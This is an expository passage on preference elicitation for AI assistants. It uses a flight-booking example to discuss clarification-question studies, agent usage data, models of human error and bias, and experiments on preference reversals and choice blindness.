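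The 4,320 tasks came in pairs that looked alike, except that the model should act in one and ask or propose a change in the other. A program worked out the right response to each. GPT-6-Astra chose the right type of response in 92.6% of tasks, but got both tasks right in only 85.6% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should simply have acted. It failed to act on 14% of those tasks and made an error on fewer than 1% of the rest. Claude-5-Sonnet made 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have acted.

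The instructions for the answer made a large difference. Li and colleagues also compared three versions of them on half of the tasks: the original, one that specified exactly what each type of answer had to contain, and one that did this and asked for evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference.

| Model | Both tasks in a pair right, original instructions | With exact answer requirements | With evidence as well |
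|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 85.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 74.1% | 81.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 84.4% | 91.6% | 94.0% |

Listing the best option under each possibility approximates the calculation of whether to ask or act. If the same option is best every time, the system has no reason to ask. That may be why the evidence helped, although the extra instructions could also have made the models more careful in general.

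These results seem to conflict with the finding by Huang and colleagues that models given incomplete requests tend to answer anyway, possibly because Li and colleagues' tasks state that something is missing and offer asking as an option, whereas everyday requests give no sign of what the user left out. A model could easily ask too often when it can see that something is missing and too rarely when it can't. The tasks also include no probabilities and no penalty for asking, so the right answer is to ask whenever the missing preference could change the choice, even if a change is very unlikely and would hardly matter.

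In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied gaps that the assistant can't see. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant, the small model Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description for an image generator. Its reward in training was the share of the missing details it recovered.

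When allowed one question per missing detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the missing details and the trained one recovered 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered about the same share (14.8% and 13.6%), so the improvement came from the questions and not from better guessing.

Deciding when to stop asking was harder. When the assistant could choose how many questions to ask, the trained versions asked fewer than there were missing details and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Training had always used a fixed number of questions, with no penalty for each one, so the assistant had little reason to learn when to stop. Training some versions with simulated users who ran out of patience didn't help them with impatient users later.

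In a study with 76 people, participants saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and then answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. Each did six rounds, half with the trained assistant and half with the untrained one, for 456 rounds in total.

| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
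| Words exchanged in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got better images from fewer questions and in less time, even though the questions were longer and drew longer answers. The gains in similarity were small on a scale where 1 means identical. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped earlier because they felt they had communicated the important details, but longer questions may also have tired them sooner. The number of questions is a poor measure of effort, because one long question can take more work than two short ones. The participants could also look at the photograph throughout, whereas a traveller choosing a flight has no such reference.

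### Asking in everyday use

Companies that run AI agents can observe how often those agents ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software, in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic counted by turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted Claude more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post about the research by the software company Cosmic. These rates fit Anthropic's own statement that Claude asked more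 than twice as often as people interrupted on those tasks, in a summary reposted by CFA UK, an investment professionals' body.

Only some of these stops were attempts to find out what the user wanted. According to Anthropic, Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%. It also stopped to gather test results (21%), request passwords or access (12%) or seek approval for an action (11%). When people interrupted Claude, it was most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

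Users seem to adjust their supervision to how serious a mistake would be. As they gained experience, they let Claude work without approval for each action in over 40% of sessions, up from about 20%, but they also interrupted about 9% of turns, up from 5%. This makes sense for software, where changes are usually easy to test and reverse. Across Anthropic's wider business, which includes other companies' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Asking matters most before these actions, but they are so rare that an average over all turns shows almost nothing about them.

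Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. This might mean users would rather answer questions about the goal than about the code, but it may also reflect which decisions Claude brought to them.

These rates don't measure whether Claude asked the right questions. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features such as a planning mode could affect how often Claude asks. The rate per turn may also rise with complexity because turns on complex tasks involve more steps, and so more chances to ask, even if Claude is no better at recognising uncertainty.

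A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does, but the data don't include what Claude would have done without the answer. If Claude offers two approaches and the user picks the one it would have used anyway, that stop counts the same as one that prevented a serious mistake. Interruption counts also don't show how many questions Claude should have asked but didn't. People can interrupt only when they notice a problem, so a wrong guess that nobody spots counts as a turn in which no question was needed.

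## How systems allow for mistaken answers

How much weight the assistant gives an answer depends on its response model. The flight example has so far used only the logistic choice model with β = 1/30, but there are several others.

### Ways to model a mistake

The simplest is a fixed error rate. The traveller picks the worse flight with the same probability, ε, on every question:

P(A | *v*) = 1 − ε if A is better for that traveller, and ε if B is better

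*B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for systems that learn from comparisons, uses random flips like this to simulate teachers who make accidental mistakes. A fixed error rate suits accidents such as pressing the wrong key, but it describes hard choices badly, because it makes a traveller as likely to get a $500 difference wrong as a $1 difference.

The logistic model has the opposite weakness. Write *D* for U(A) − U(B) and σ(*x*) for 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), so that the model is P(A | *v*) = σ(β × *D*). If the assistant offers to save ten hours for $600, this model expects a $90 traveller to refuse about once in 22,000 offers. People surely misclick more often than that, and a single misclick would almost eliminate the correct hypothesis. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a formula that combines the two models:

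P(A | *v*) = *q* × σ(β × *D*) + (1 − *q*) × σ(−β × *D*)

Here *q* is the probability that the recorded answer is the one the person intended. If *q* is 0.95, a single answer can shift the odds between two hypotheses by at most a factor of 19, however high the stakes.

Some people answer more carefully than others, so a system can also estimate a separate β for each person. However, choices may reveal only β multiplied by the strength of the preference, which *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates first. If the assistant asked only about layovers and legroom, a careful traveller with mild preferences would look the same as a careless one with strong preferences. Offering flights at several prices can separate β from *v*, because the flight formula fixes the value of a dollar. But one β per person is still a bad description of somebody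 who compares flights much more carefully at noon than at midnight.

β can therefore vary by question instead. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability *b* that a known psychological bias influenced an answer, and then set

β = σ(*k* × (*t* − *b*))

where *t* is a threshold and *k* controls how sharply trust falls around it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each answer a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

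P(answer) = *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the person's true preference matches the answer. At *w* = ½ the answer carries no information, and below ½ it counts as evidence for the opposite preference.

Lowering β treats a suspicious answer as close to random, which poorly describes a bias that pushes answers in a predictable direction. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model such biases directly. They start from the standard planning equation, in which an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value *V* of what follows, and change one part of it at a time.

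| Bias | Change to the calculation | How it might affect a traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | Multiply *V* by a number γ that is too low | Saves money today and regrets it in the airport |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Use (reward + *V*) / (1 + *kV*) | Plans to pay for comfort on future trips but never on this one |
| Optimism | Multiply each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value), then rescale | Assumes that a tight connection will work out |
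| Loss aversion | Count a gain of *x* as log(1 + *x*) and a loss as −*c* × log(1 + *x*) | Minds a $50 surcharge more than they enjoy a $50 discount |

Each formula describes one bias, so a system that uses it will misread people who have a different bias or several at once. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences together with several biases: discounting, planning only one step ahead, repeating the previous action and occasional random lapses. This predicted held-out choices better than assuming optimal planning did. However, the subjects were language models playing economic games, and people may err differently.

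### What one slip does to the estimate

Suppose a traveller who values an hour at $90 mistakenly rejects the flight that costs $150 more and saves three hours. The assistant starts with equal priors. The table compares the usual response model, in which 1/β is $30, with a more cautious one in which it is $120.

| Value of an hour (*v*) | Chance of rejecting A, $30 scale | Posterior | Chance of rejecting A, $120 scale | Posterior |
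|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.982 | 0.52 | 0.731 | 0.45 |
| $30 | 0.881 | 0.47 | 0.622 | 0.38 |
| $90 | 0.018 | 0.01 | 0.269 | 0.17 |

After one mistaken answer, an assistant using the $30 scale nearly rules out the truth, while one using the $120 scale still gives it a one-in-six chance. If travellers are as unreliable as the $120 scale implies, about one in six of those who reject the flight are $90 travellers, but an assistant using the $30 scale will estimate one in a hundred.

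That can change the next booking. Suppose the assistant asks nothing more and later finds a flight that saves three hours for $75. On the $30 scale, it now estimates that those hours are worth about $60 to the traveller and books the slower flight, which leaves this traveller $195 worse off. On the $120 scale, its estimate is about $93 and it books the faster flight.

A more cautious assistant has to ask more questions. The next table shows how many $150 questions it needs to ask a traveller whose value is $90 before it is 95% sure of that value.

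| | $30 scale | $120 scale |
|---|---|---|
| No slips | 2 | 5 |
| Only the first answer is a slip | 5 | 7 |

So the confident assistant reaches the right answer sooner even after a mistaken answer, provided that it keeps asking and the traveller doesn't make another mistake. However, it may stop asking too early, because after the first refusal it assigns only a 1% probability to this being a $90 traveller.

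Caution also makes each question look less useful. On the $120 scale, the first $150 question yields 0.12 bits instead of 0.69, and its value for the $150 booking falls from about $36 to $11. If an interruption costs the traveller $15, the cautious assistant will book without asking unless it plans several questions ahead.

### Testing the wrong β

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of setting β. Simulated people taught a system which squares of a grid they liked by demonstrating a route, choosing between two routes or stopping the system partway along one. One version of the system assumed β = 1 for everybody. Another estimated β from practice problems in which the person pursued a goal the system already knew. A third used the true value.

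When the simulated people made many mistakes, the default β led to much worse choices than the estimated one, which did about as well as the true value. Assuming people were less reliable than they really were did much less harm. Ghosal and colleagues prove some results that help explain the difference. If someone never makes mistakes, their true reward function is always among those that best fit the answers, whatever β the system assumes. But if they do make a mistake, the probability of that answer under their true reward function is at most

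exp(−β × loss from the mistake)

which shrinks exponentially as β grows. The $90 traveller's slip loses $120, so this limit is 0.018 on the $30 scale and 0.37 on the $120 scale.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise underestimating β when in doubt. Their tests fixed the number of answers, though, so they don't measure how many more questions a cautious system would need. Underestimating β can also lead a system to ask the wrong kind of question. In one experiment, comparisons were very reliable and demonstrations very unreliable, and a system that assumed β = 1 for both chose its questions badly. Even when people were equally reliable at both, comparisons gave more information if people were error-prone (low β), while demonstrations gave more if they were careful (high β).

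Seven people then took part in a study with controls that made demonstrations difficult. Estimating β helped with the demonstrations but not with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the system could choose which of the two to ask for. Estimating β required people to act on goals that the experimenters assigned. A travel assistant could try this by asking someone to choose flights as though an hour were worth $50, but people may be more or less careful when the trip is their own.

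### When mistakes follow a pattern

Both the fixed error rate and the logistic model treat each mistake as independent of the others. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) argue that people deviate consistently. They give the example of someone who walks to work by a slightly longer route four days in a row. If the system already knows that the person wants a short walk, the logistic model treats the four days as unrelated mistakes and predicts the shortest route on the fifth, whereas a human observer would predict the longer route again.

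Their remedy is to apply the logistic formula to whole habits instead of single actions:

P(habit) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward from following that habit)

The system gives good habits a higher probability than bad ones, but once it has seen part of a habit, it predicts the rest. Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The system predicted the players' actions far better than the logistic model, which in some kitchens did no better than chance, and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. The goal of the game was known in advance, so the study tested predicting behaviour from wants. Inferring wants from behaviour may be harder.

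Habits make repeated answers less informative to a travel assistant. Suppose the traveller refuses the $150 offer five times. If the assistant treats mistakes as independent, the probability of $90 falls to about one in a billion. If it allows a 5% chance that this traveller always clicks the cheaper flight without reading further, the probability falls only to about 3%.

Patterns in a user's mistakes can also cause a consistent error in the estimate. Suppose the traveller pays the fare today but waits in the airport next month, and gives next month's discomfort only a third of its proper weight. A $90 traveller with this bias answers exactly like a $30 traveller without it. An assistant using the logistic model will become more and more certain of $30, and no choice of β will fix that.

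Chan and colleagues measured this kind of damage by simulating people with each of the biases in the table above and a few others. When the system assumed ordinary logistic mistakes, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. When it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it often did much better than with the logistic model.

They also found that biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than perfectly rational behaviour, as long as the system models the bias correctly. This was true at some strength for every type of bias they tried except loss aversion. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned well ahead merged in the same way whether or not they liked speed, so the manoeuvre revealed almost nothing about their preferences. A driver who planned only a short way ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if they cared a lot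 about speed, and their behaviour revealed about half of what there was to learn.

Ordinary mistakes can be informative for the same reason. If travellers never made mistakes, a $10 traveller and a $30 traveller would both refuse the $150 offer every time, and repeating the question would not distinguish them. Under the logistic model, the first accepts 2% of the time and the second 12%, so repeating the question eventually does distinguish them, but it takes more repetitions than most people would tolerate. The results also depend on having the correct model of the bias, and they come entirely from simulated people.

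Horter and colleagues use a less demanding method that only has to detect that an answer is probably biased. They tested it on quiz questions that tempt people into well-known errors, such as judging that a woman is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. In the training data, simulated annotators preferred the tempting wrong answer three times out of four.

| How the system set β | Correct answers after training |
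|---|---|
| Same β for every answer (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1), or a random one | about 1.7% |
| β set by a language model's estimate of bias | 67.6% |
| No training on these data | 42.4% |

A fixed β fails at any value because it discounts good and bad answers equally, so the majority answer still decides the result. The new method's accuracy depends heavily on how well the judge recognises bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed for the four types where the judge was barely better than guessing.

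Unlike an answer to a quiz question, a traveller's taste for window seats can't be right or wrong. A judge that mistakes an unusual preference for a bias would discount what makes this user different. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret answers only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational.

More realistic models of people also make learning harder. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, reports that two algorithms tested on simulated teachers did well only when the teachers made no errors. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call for models that vary by person and situation and change over time. They welcome *B-Pref*'s simulated mistakes but point out that these are not based on human data or the psychology of bias.

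### When the preference itself varies

An inconsistent answer may reflect a change in what the user wants rather than a mistake. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, distinguish two sources of inconsistency. With response noise, the traveller always values an hour at $90 but sometimes reports the wrong choice. With preference noise, the value changes, perhaps because the traveller is tired on some days and rested on others.

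Keswani and colleagues were interested in moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. They simulated people who score each option by adding up weighted features **w** · **x**, and who choose **x** over **x**′ as follows:

- response noise: if **w** · (**x** − **x**′) + *e* > 0, where *e* is a random error
- preference noise: if (**w** + **n**) · (**x** − **x**′) > 0, where **n** is a random change in the weights, drawn afresh for each question

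One experiment compared random questions with two methods of active questioning, which use earlier answers to choose the next question. One method was Bayesian and chose questions by information gain. The other asked about the pair for which its current model's prediction was least certain. Each simulated person answered up to 50 questions, and the learned weights were then used to predict 1,000 further choices.

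The Bayesian method beat random questions even with a lot of response noise. At one fairly high noise level, it was ahead after as few as 20 questions. The other active method lost most of its advantage as response noise grew. Under preference noise, both active methods did about as well as random questions at almost every level tested.

The formulas suggest why. The response error *e* stays the same size whatever the options are, so it is less likely to change the answer when the options differ more in value. Preference noise is multiplied by the difference between the options. If the traveller's value of an hour varies from day to day, offering to save ten hours instead of three increases the value of the saving and its variation in the same proportion, so choosing questions well can't avoid this noise. Active methods also tend to ask about close calls, where a small shift in the weights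 reverses the answer.

Some of the contrast may come from the amount of noise rather than its type. The features ran from 1 to 10, so one unit of preference noise typically shifts the comparison between two random options by about 4, while one unit of response noise shifts it by 1. The same number on both scales therefore doesn't mean that people's answers are equally noisy.

Active questioning could do worse than random questioning when a preference changed permanently partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions within 10 to 20 more answers. With ten features and a late change, both active methods were often no better than random questions and sometimes worse, because they were still choosing questions based on outdated answers. They also lost much of their advantage when the person's answers depended on features that the system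 couldn't see. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight and allowing for more complicated preferences, but a designer has to know which problem to expect.

### Whether behaviour can reveal what someone wants

Every response model so far assumes some connection between wants and choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a system could learn without assuming one. They split a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is whatever turns the person's wants into behaviour, including every bias and mistake:

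behaviour = *p*(*R*)

The system observes only the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. This is because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the person wants.

A traveller who always books the cheapest flight may want to save money and be good at it, may want to waste as much money as possible and be perfectly bad at it, or may want nothing in particular and just be following a rule. All three explanations predict the same bookings on every route, so watching the traveller for longer can't show which one is right. The theorem already assumes that the system can predict the person perfectly.

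*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* notes a small version of this problem in models that allow a negative β. Reversing both everyone's preferences and the sign of everyone's β leaves the predictions unchanged.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and argue that this doesn't help:

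1. Any explanation of the behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.
2. "This person wants to do exactly what they do" and "this person wants nothing and follows these rules" add almost nothing to that description. They are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
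4. A sensible explanation must also specify how biased the person is in each situation, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That makes it longer.

The first three steps have been proved, given a reasonable choice of programming language. The fourth is a conjecture, based partly on the fact that people disagree about what counts as rational. If the conjecture is right, preferring simpler explanations leads towards the absurd ones.

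People can work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and rationality that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. A system needs such assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann call them "normative" and hope a few simple ones will be enough.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a more encouraging result about how accurate the assumptions have to be. They first show that a tiny error in the response model can in principle ruin the estimate, but only if somebody designs the error to fall on exactly the actions the system observes. They then prove that in less contrived cases

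average squared error in the estimated wants ≤ (2/*c*) × error in the response model

The second error measures how far the person's real behaviour differs from what the model predicts for someone with their wants, averaged over the situations that arise. The number *c* is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on wants. The result needs two main assumptions:

- Behaviour responds smoothly and consistently to wants. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, wanting chocolate even more never makes them switch to vanilla.
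- Different wants lead to different behaviour, so that if the response model were right, the data would single out one answer.

The first seems mild, though Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it fails. They also tested the idea on recordings of ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game where the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. As Hong and colleagues moved the response model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved.

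This makes better response models worth developing, but it doesn't refute the impossibility result. The second assumption rules out by definition the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Calculating the error in the response model also requires already knowing what the person wants. The experimenters knew this in *Lunar Lander* because they had chosen the location of the pad.

Some natural assumptions are also too weak. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still finding out what suits them. If a system assumes only that this person's choices become nearly as good as possible over time, it isn't guaranteed to learn all their preferences, because the choices may not show how they rank the options they reject. Assuming that the person makes logistic mistakes does give that guarantee, because they would then pick every option occasionally.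 But to follow the logistic model exactly, the person would have to know precisely how good each option is, and someone who is still learning doesn't.

A fairly modest assumption would be enough for the short-sighted traveller. The assistant could offer the same two flights with the fare due on the day of travel, so that the cost and the wait are equally far away. The short-sighted $90 traveller would then take the faster flight about 79% of the time, compared with 12% for the patient $30 traveller, which separates two people whose earlier answers were identical. The assistant still has to assume that the second answers reflect what the traveller really wants and that reluctance to pay today is a mistake, though a traveller who is short of money this month might reasonably disagree.

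## How consistent people's answers are

Any response model needs a figure for how often people contradict themselves. The simplest way to get one is to ask people the same question twice.

### Asking twice

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently people decide who should get a kidney transplant. Participants read descriptions of two hypothetical patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. People could take part in up to five sessions, about two days apart, with 60 comparisons in each. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise them.

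Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated case differed from the person's usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the case. Answers changed least often when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and more often when the features were evenly split. Answers were also less stable among people who took more features into account and, to a small extent, among people who took longer to answer. These figures may be too low for the general public, because the people who kept coming back may have been more careful than the other 823 who passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions.

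*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a smaller test that is closer to everyday use of AI. Participants compared two replies to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One reply drew on stored information about them and the other didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

| First answer | Pairs repeated | Same reply preferred again |
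|---|---|---|
| One reply slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| One reply much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% |

With so few people, the overall figure could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. Some people may also have changed their answer to "about the same" instead of reversing their preference.

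The 68% agreement rate can't be compared directly with the kidney results, which look much better, because the two studies measure different things. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers will disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time and agree 68% of the time. The replies are therefore about as close in consistency to the hardest kidney cases as could be expected from two such different tasks.

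In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, in which people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they gave months later. Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI replies on a 100-point scale. When the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, so it is unclear what lasting preference any of those scores could express.

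### What unstable answers do to a fitted model

Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions for the same person tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Predictions from two models fitted to 60 answers each would differ somewhat even if the person's preferences never changed, so the evidence of change here is the modest decline in agreement over time.

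The researchers then grouped people by whether their repeated answers were stable and whether the models fitted to their answers were stable. Models trained on one person's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people unstable on both measures than for the 147 stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model predicted every group less accurately than the individual models did.

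Some of this gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, a system that knew all their usual answers would still be wrong 20% of the time. But in three of four tests, models trained on one session also became less accurate for the least stable group as people answered more questions, which wouldn't happen if people departed from their usual answers at a constant rate.

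The people with stable answers changed too, relying more and more on whichever feature they considered most important. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or working out what they thought. A system should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that it's impossible to tell which it was from choices alone, even over several sessions.

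### Three reasons for a changed answer

Suppose the traveller refuses to pay $150 to save three hours, then accepts the same offer a week later. There are at least three possible explanations:

- They slipped. They meant to accept the first time but misread the fare.
- They changed their mind, perhaps because they sat through a six-hour layover in between and hated it.
- They had never decided what an hour was worth, and formed a preference each time from whatever the question brought to mind. Psychologists call this preference construction.

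A system can look for different patterns in each case.

| Test | Slip | Change of mind | Preference formed while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question within minutes | Sometimes changes | Stays the same | Often stays the same, because the person remembers the first answer |
| Repeat it over several days | Changes about as often as before | Changes once and stays changed | May change back and forth |
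| Change the wording, order or type of question | No predictable effect | No predictable effect | Shifts in a predictable direction |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend several of these checks and tried the one for wording on a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. When the same person rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The wording probably affected the ratings, but the person may also have thought the requests were for different things, because the second sounds more like ordinary engineering.

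None of these tests can detect a consistent misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give very consistent ratings that do not measure what the researchers intended.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The classic evidence for preference construction comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

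- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

Both bets win about $3.95 on average. Roughly an hour later, the students separately named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Anyone who prefers the safer bet should want more money for it. But when students had chosen the safer bet, they priced the riskier one higher 83% of the time. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 6% of the time. Random mistakes would not produce such a lopsided pattern. The students were not indifferent between the bets either, because they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

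Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. People choosing have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reports the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino and in cases without risk. In one experiment, 74% of choices favoured $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but people put a higher price on the later payment 75% of the time.

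A system can't detect this kind of inconsistency by repeating the same question. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen the safer of two bets all three times they were offered, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550.

A travel assistant could have the same problem. It could reasonably estimate *v* by asking either "Which of these flights would you take?" or "How much would you pay to save three hours?", but the second question draws attention to money and may well produce a different number. Asking both would show whether the answers disagree, but the assistant still wouldn't know which number to use.

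### Arbitrary numbers that people then stick to

Mentioning a number can also influence people's answers. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine and a computer keyboard. For each product, they asked each student first whether they would buy it for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer carefully.

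Students whose numbers were in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. But more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cheaper trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. They apparently knew which product they preferred but not how much either was worth to them.

To test whether the students simply didn't know enough about the products, Ariely and colleagues also had people listen to an unpleasant noise and then say how much they would have to be paid to hear it again. These people knew what they were pricing, and the noise had no market price to look up. The first number still affected their answers, and so did the order of the questions. People who had first priced a 100-second noise wanted $5.56 on average for 300 seconds of it, while those who had first priced a 600-second noise wanted $3.65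 for the same 300 seconds.

In another experiment, people considered three different suggested prices in turn, and the first influenced their final valuation more than the last did. The effect did not fade over nine rounds of listening and pricing.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often start with only a range of acceptable prices. Something arbitrary, such as a suggested price, settles the first decision, and people then keep later decisions consistent with it. Participants always asked for more money to hear a longer noise, but the overall level of their prices depended on that first decision. The experiments mostly involved students at one university, and a frequent flyer may have a much firmer idea of what an hour in an airport is worth. Rankings were more reliable than prices. When participants ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as just missing a bus, the suggested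 price had no detectable effect.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a problem with asking users to confirm or explain their choices, which an assistant might do to check for arbitrary answers. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

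People noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of 354 trials, and in no more than 26% when later mentions are included. They noticed it no more often when the two faces were less alike. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the real ones, and some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI replies. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs and wrote reasons for some of their choices. For four of each person's choices, the page asking for reasons showed the reply they had rejected under a heading that said they had chosen it. People did not object to 91% of these swaps. One person had picked the more accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet,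 that person praised it as specific and accurate.

Not everyone was fooled completely. Some wrote reasons that fitted their original choice, and some described the swap afterwards though they hadn't objected at the time. Both experiments involved choices that hardly mattered to the participants, and people would presumably look more carefully at an expensive ticket. The results also don't mean that the original choices were random, since the swap came afterwards. But they suggest that a confirmation screen is a weak check. If the assistant records the wrong flight and asks the traveller to confirm it, the traveller may agree and even give a reason. According to Wu, later experiments found that people's swapped choices influenced what they chose next, so the traveller could come to prefer what the assistant recorded by mistake.

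### How questions can create the pattern a system learns

Suppose the traveller hasn't settled on what an hour is worth to them, and the assistant starts by asking whether they would pay $150 to save three hours. They could easily answer either way. A yes raises the assistant's average for *v* from $43 to $82, while a no lowers it to $20. If the traveller says yes and keeps their later answers consistent with that, the assistant's probability that *v* is $90 rises to 98.5% after a second yes to the same offer.

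Testing the estimate on held-out choices from the same interview wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same arbitrary starting point would influence those choices too. Varying the order of questions across users would help a researcher measure the effect, but it wouldn't remove the effect for this traveller, whose interview still has to start with one particular question.

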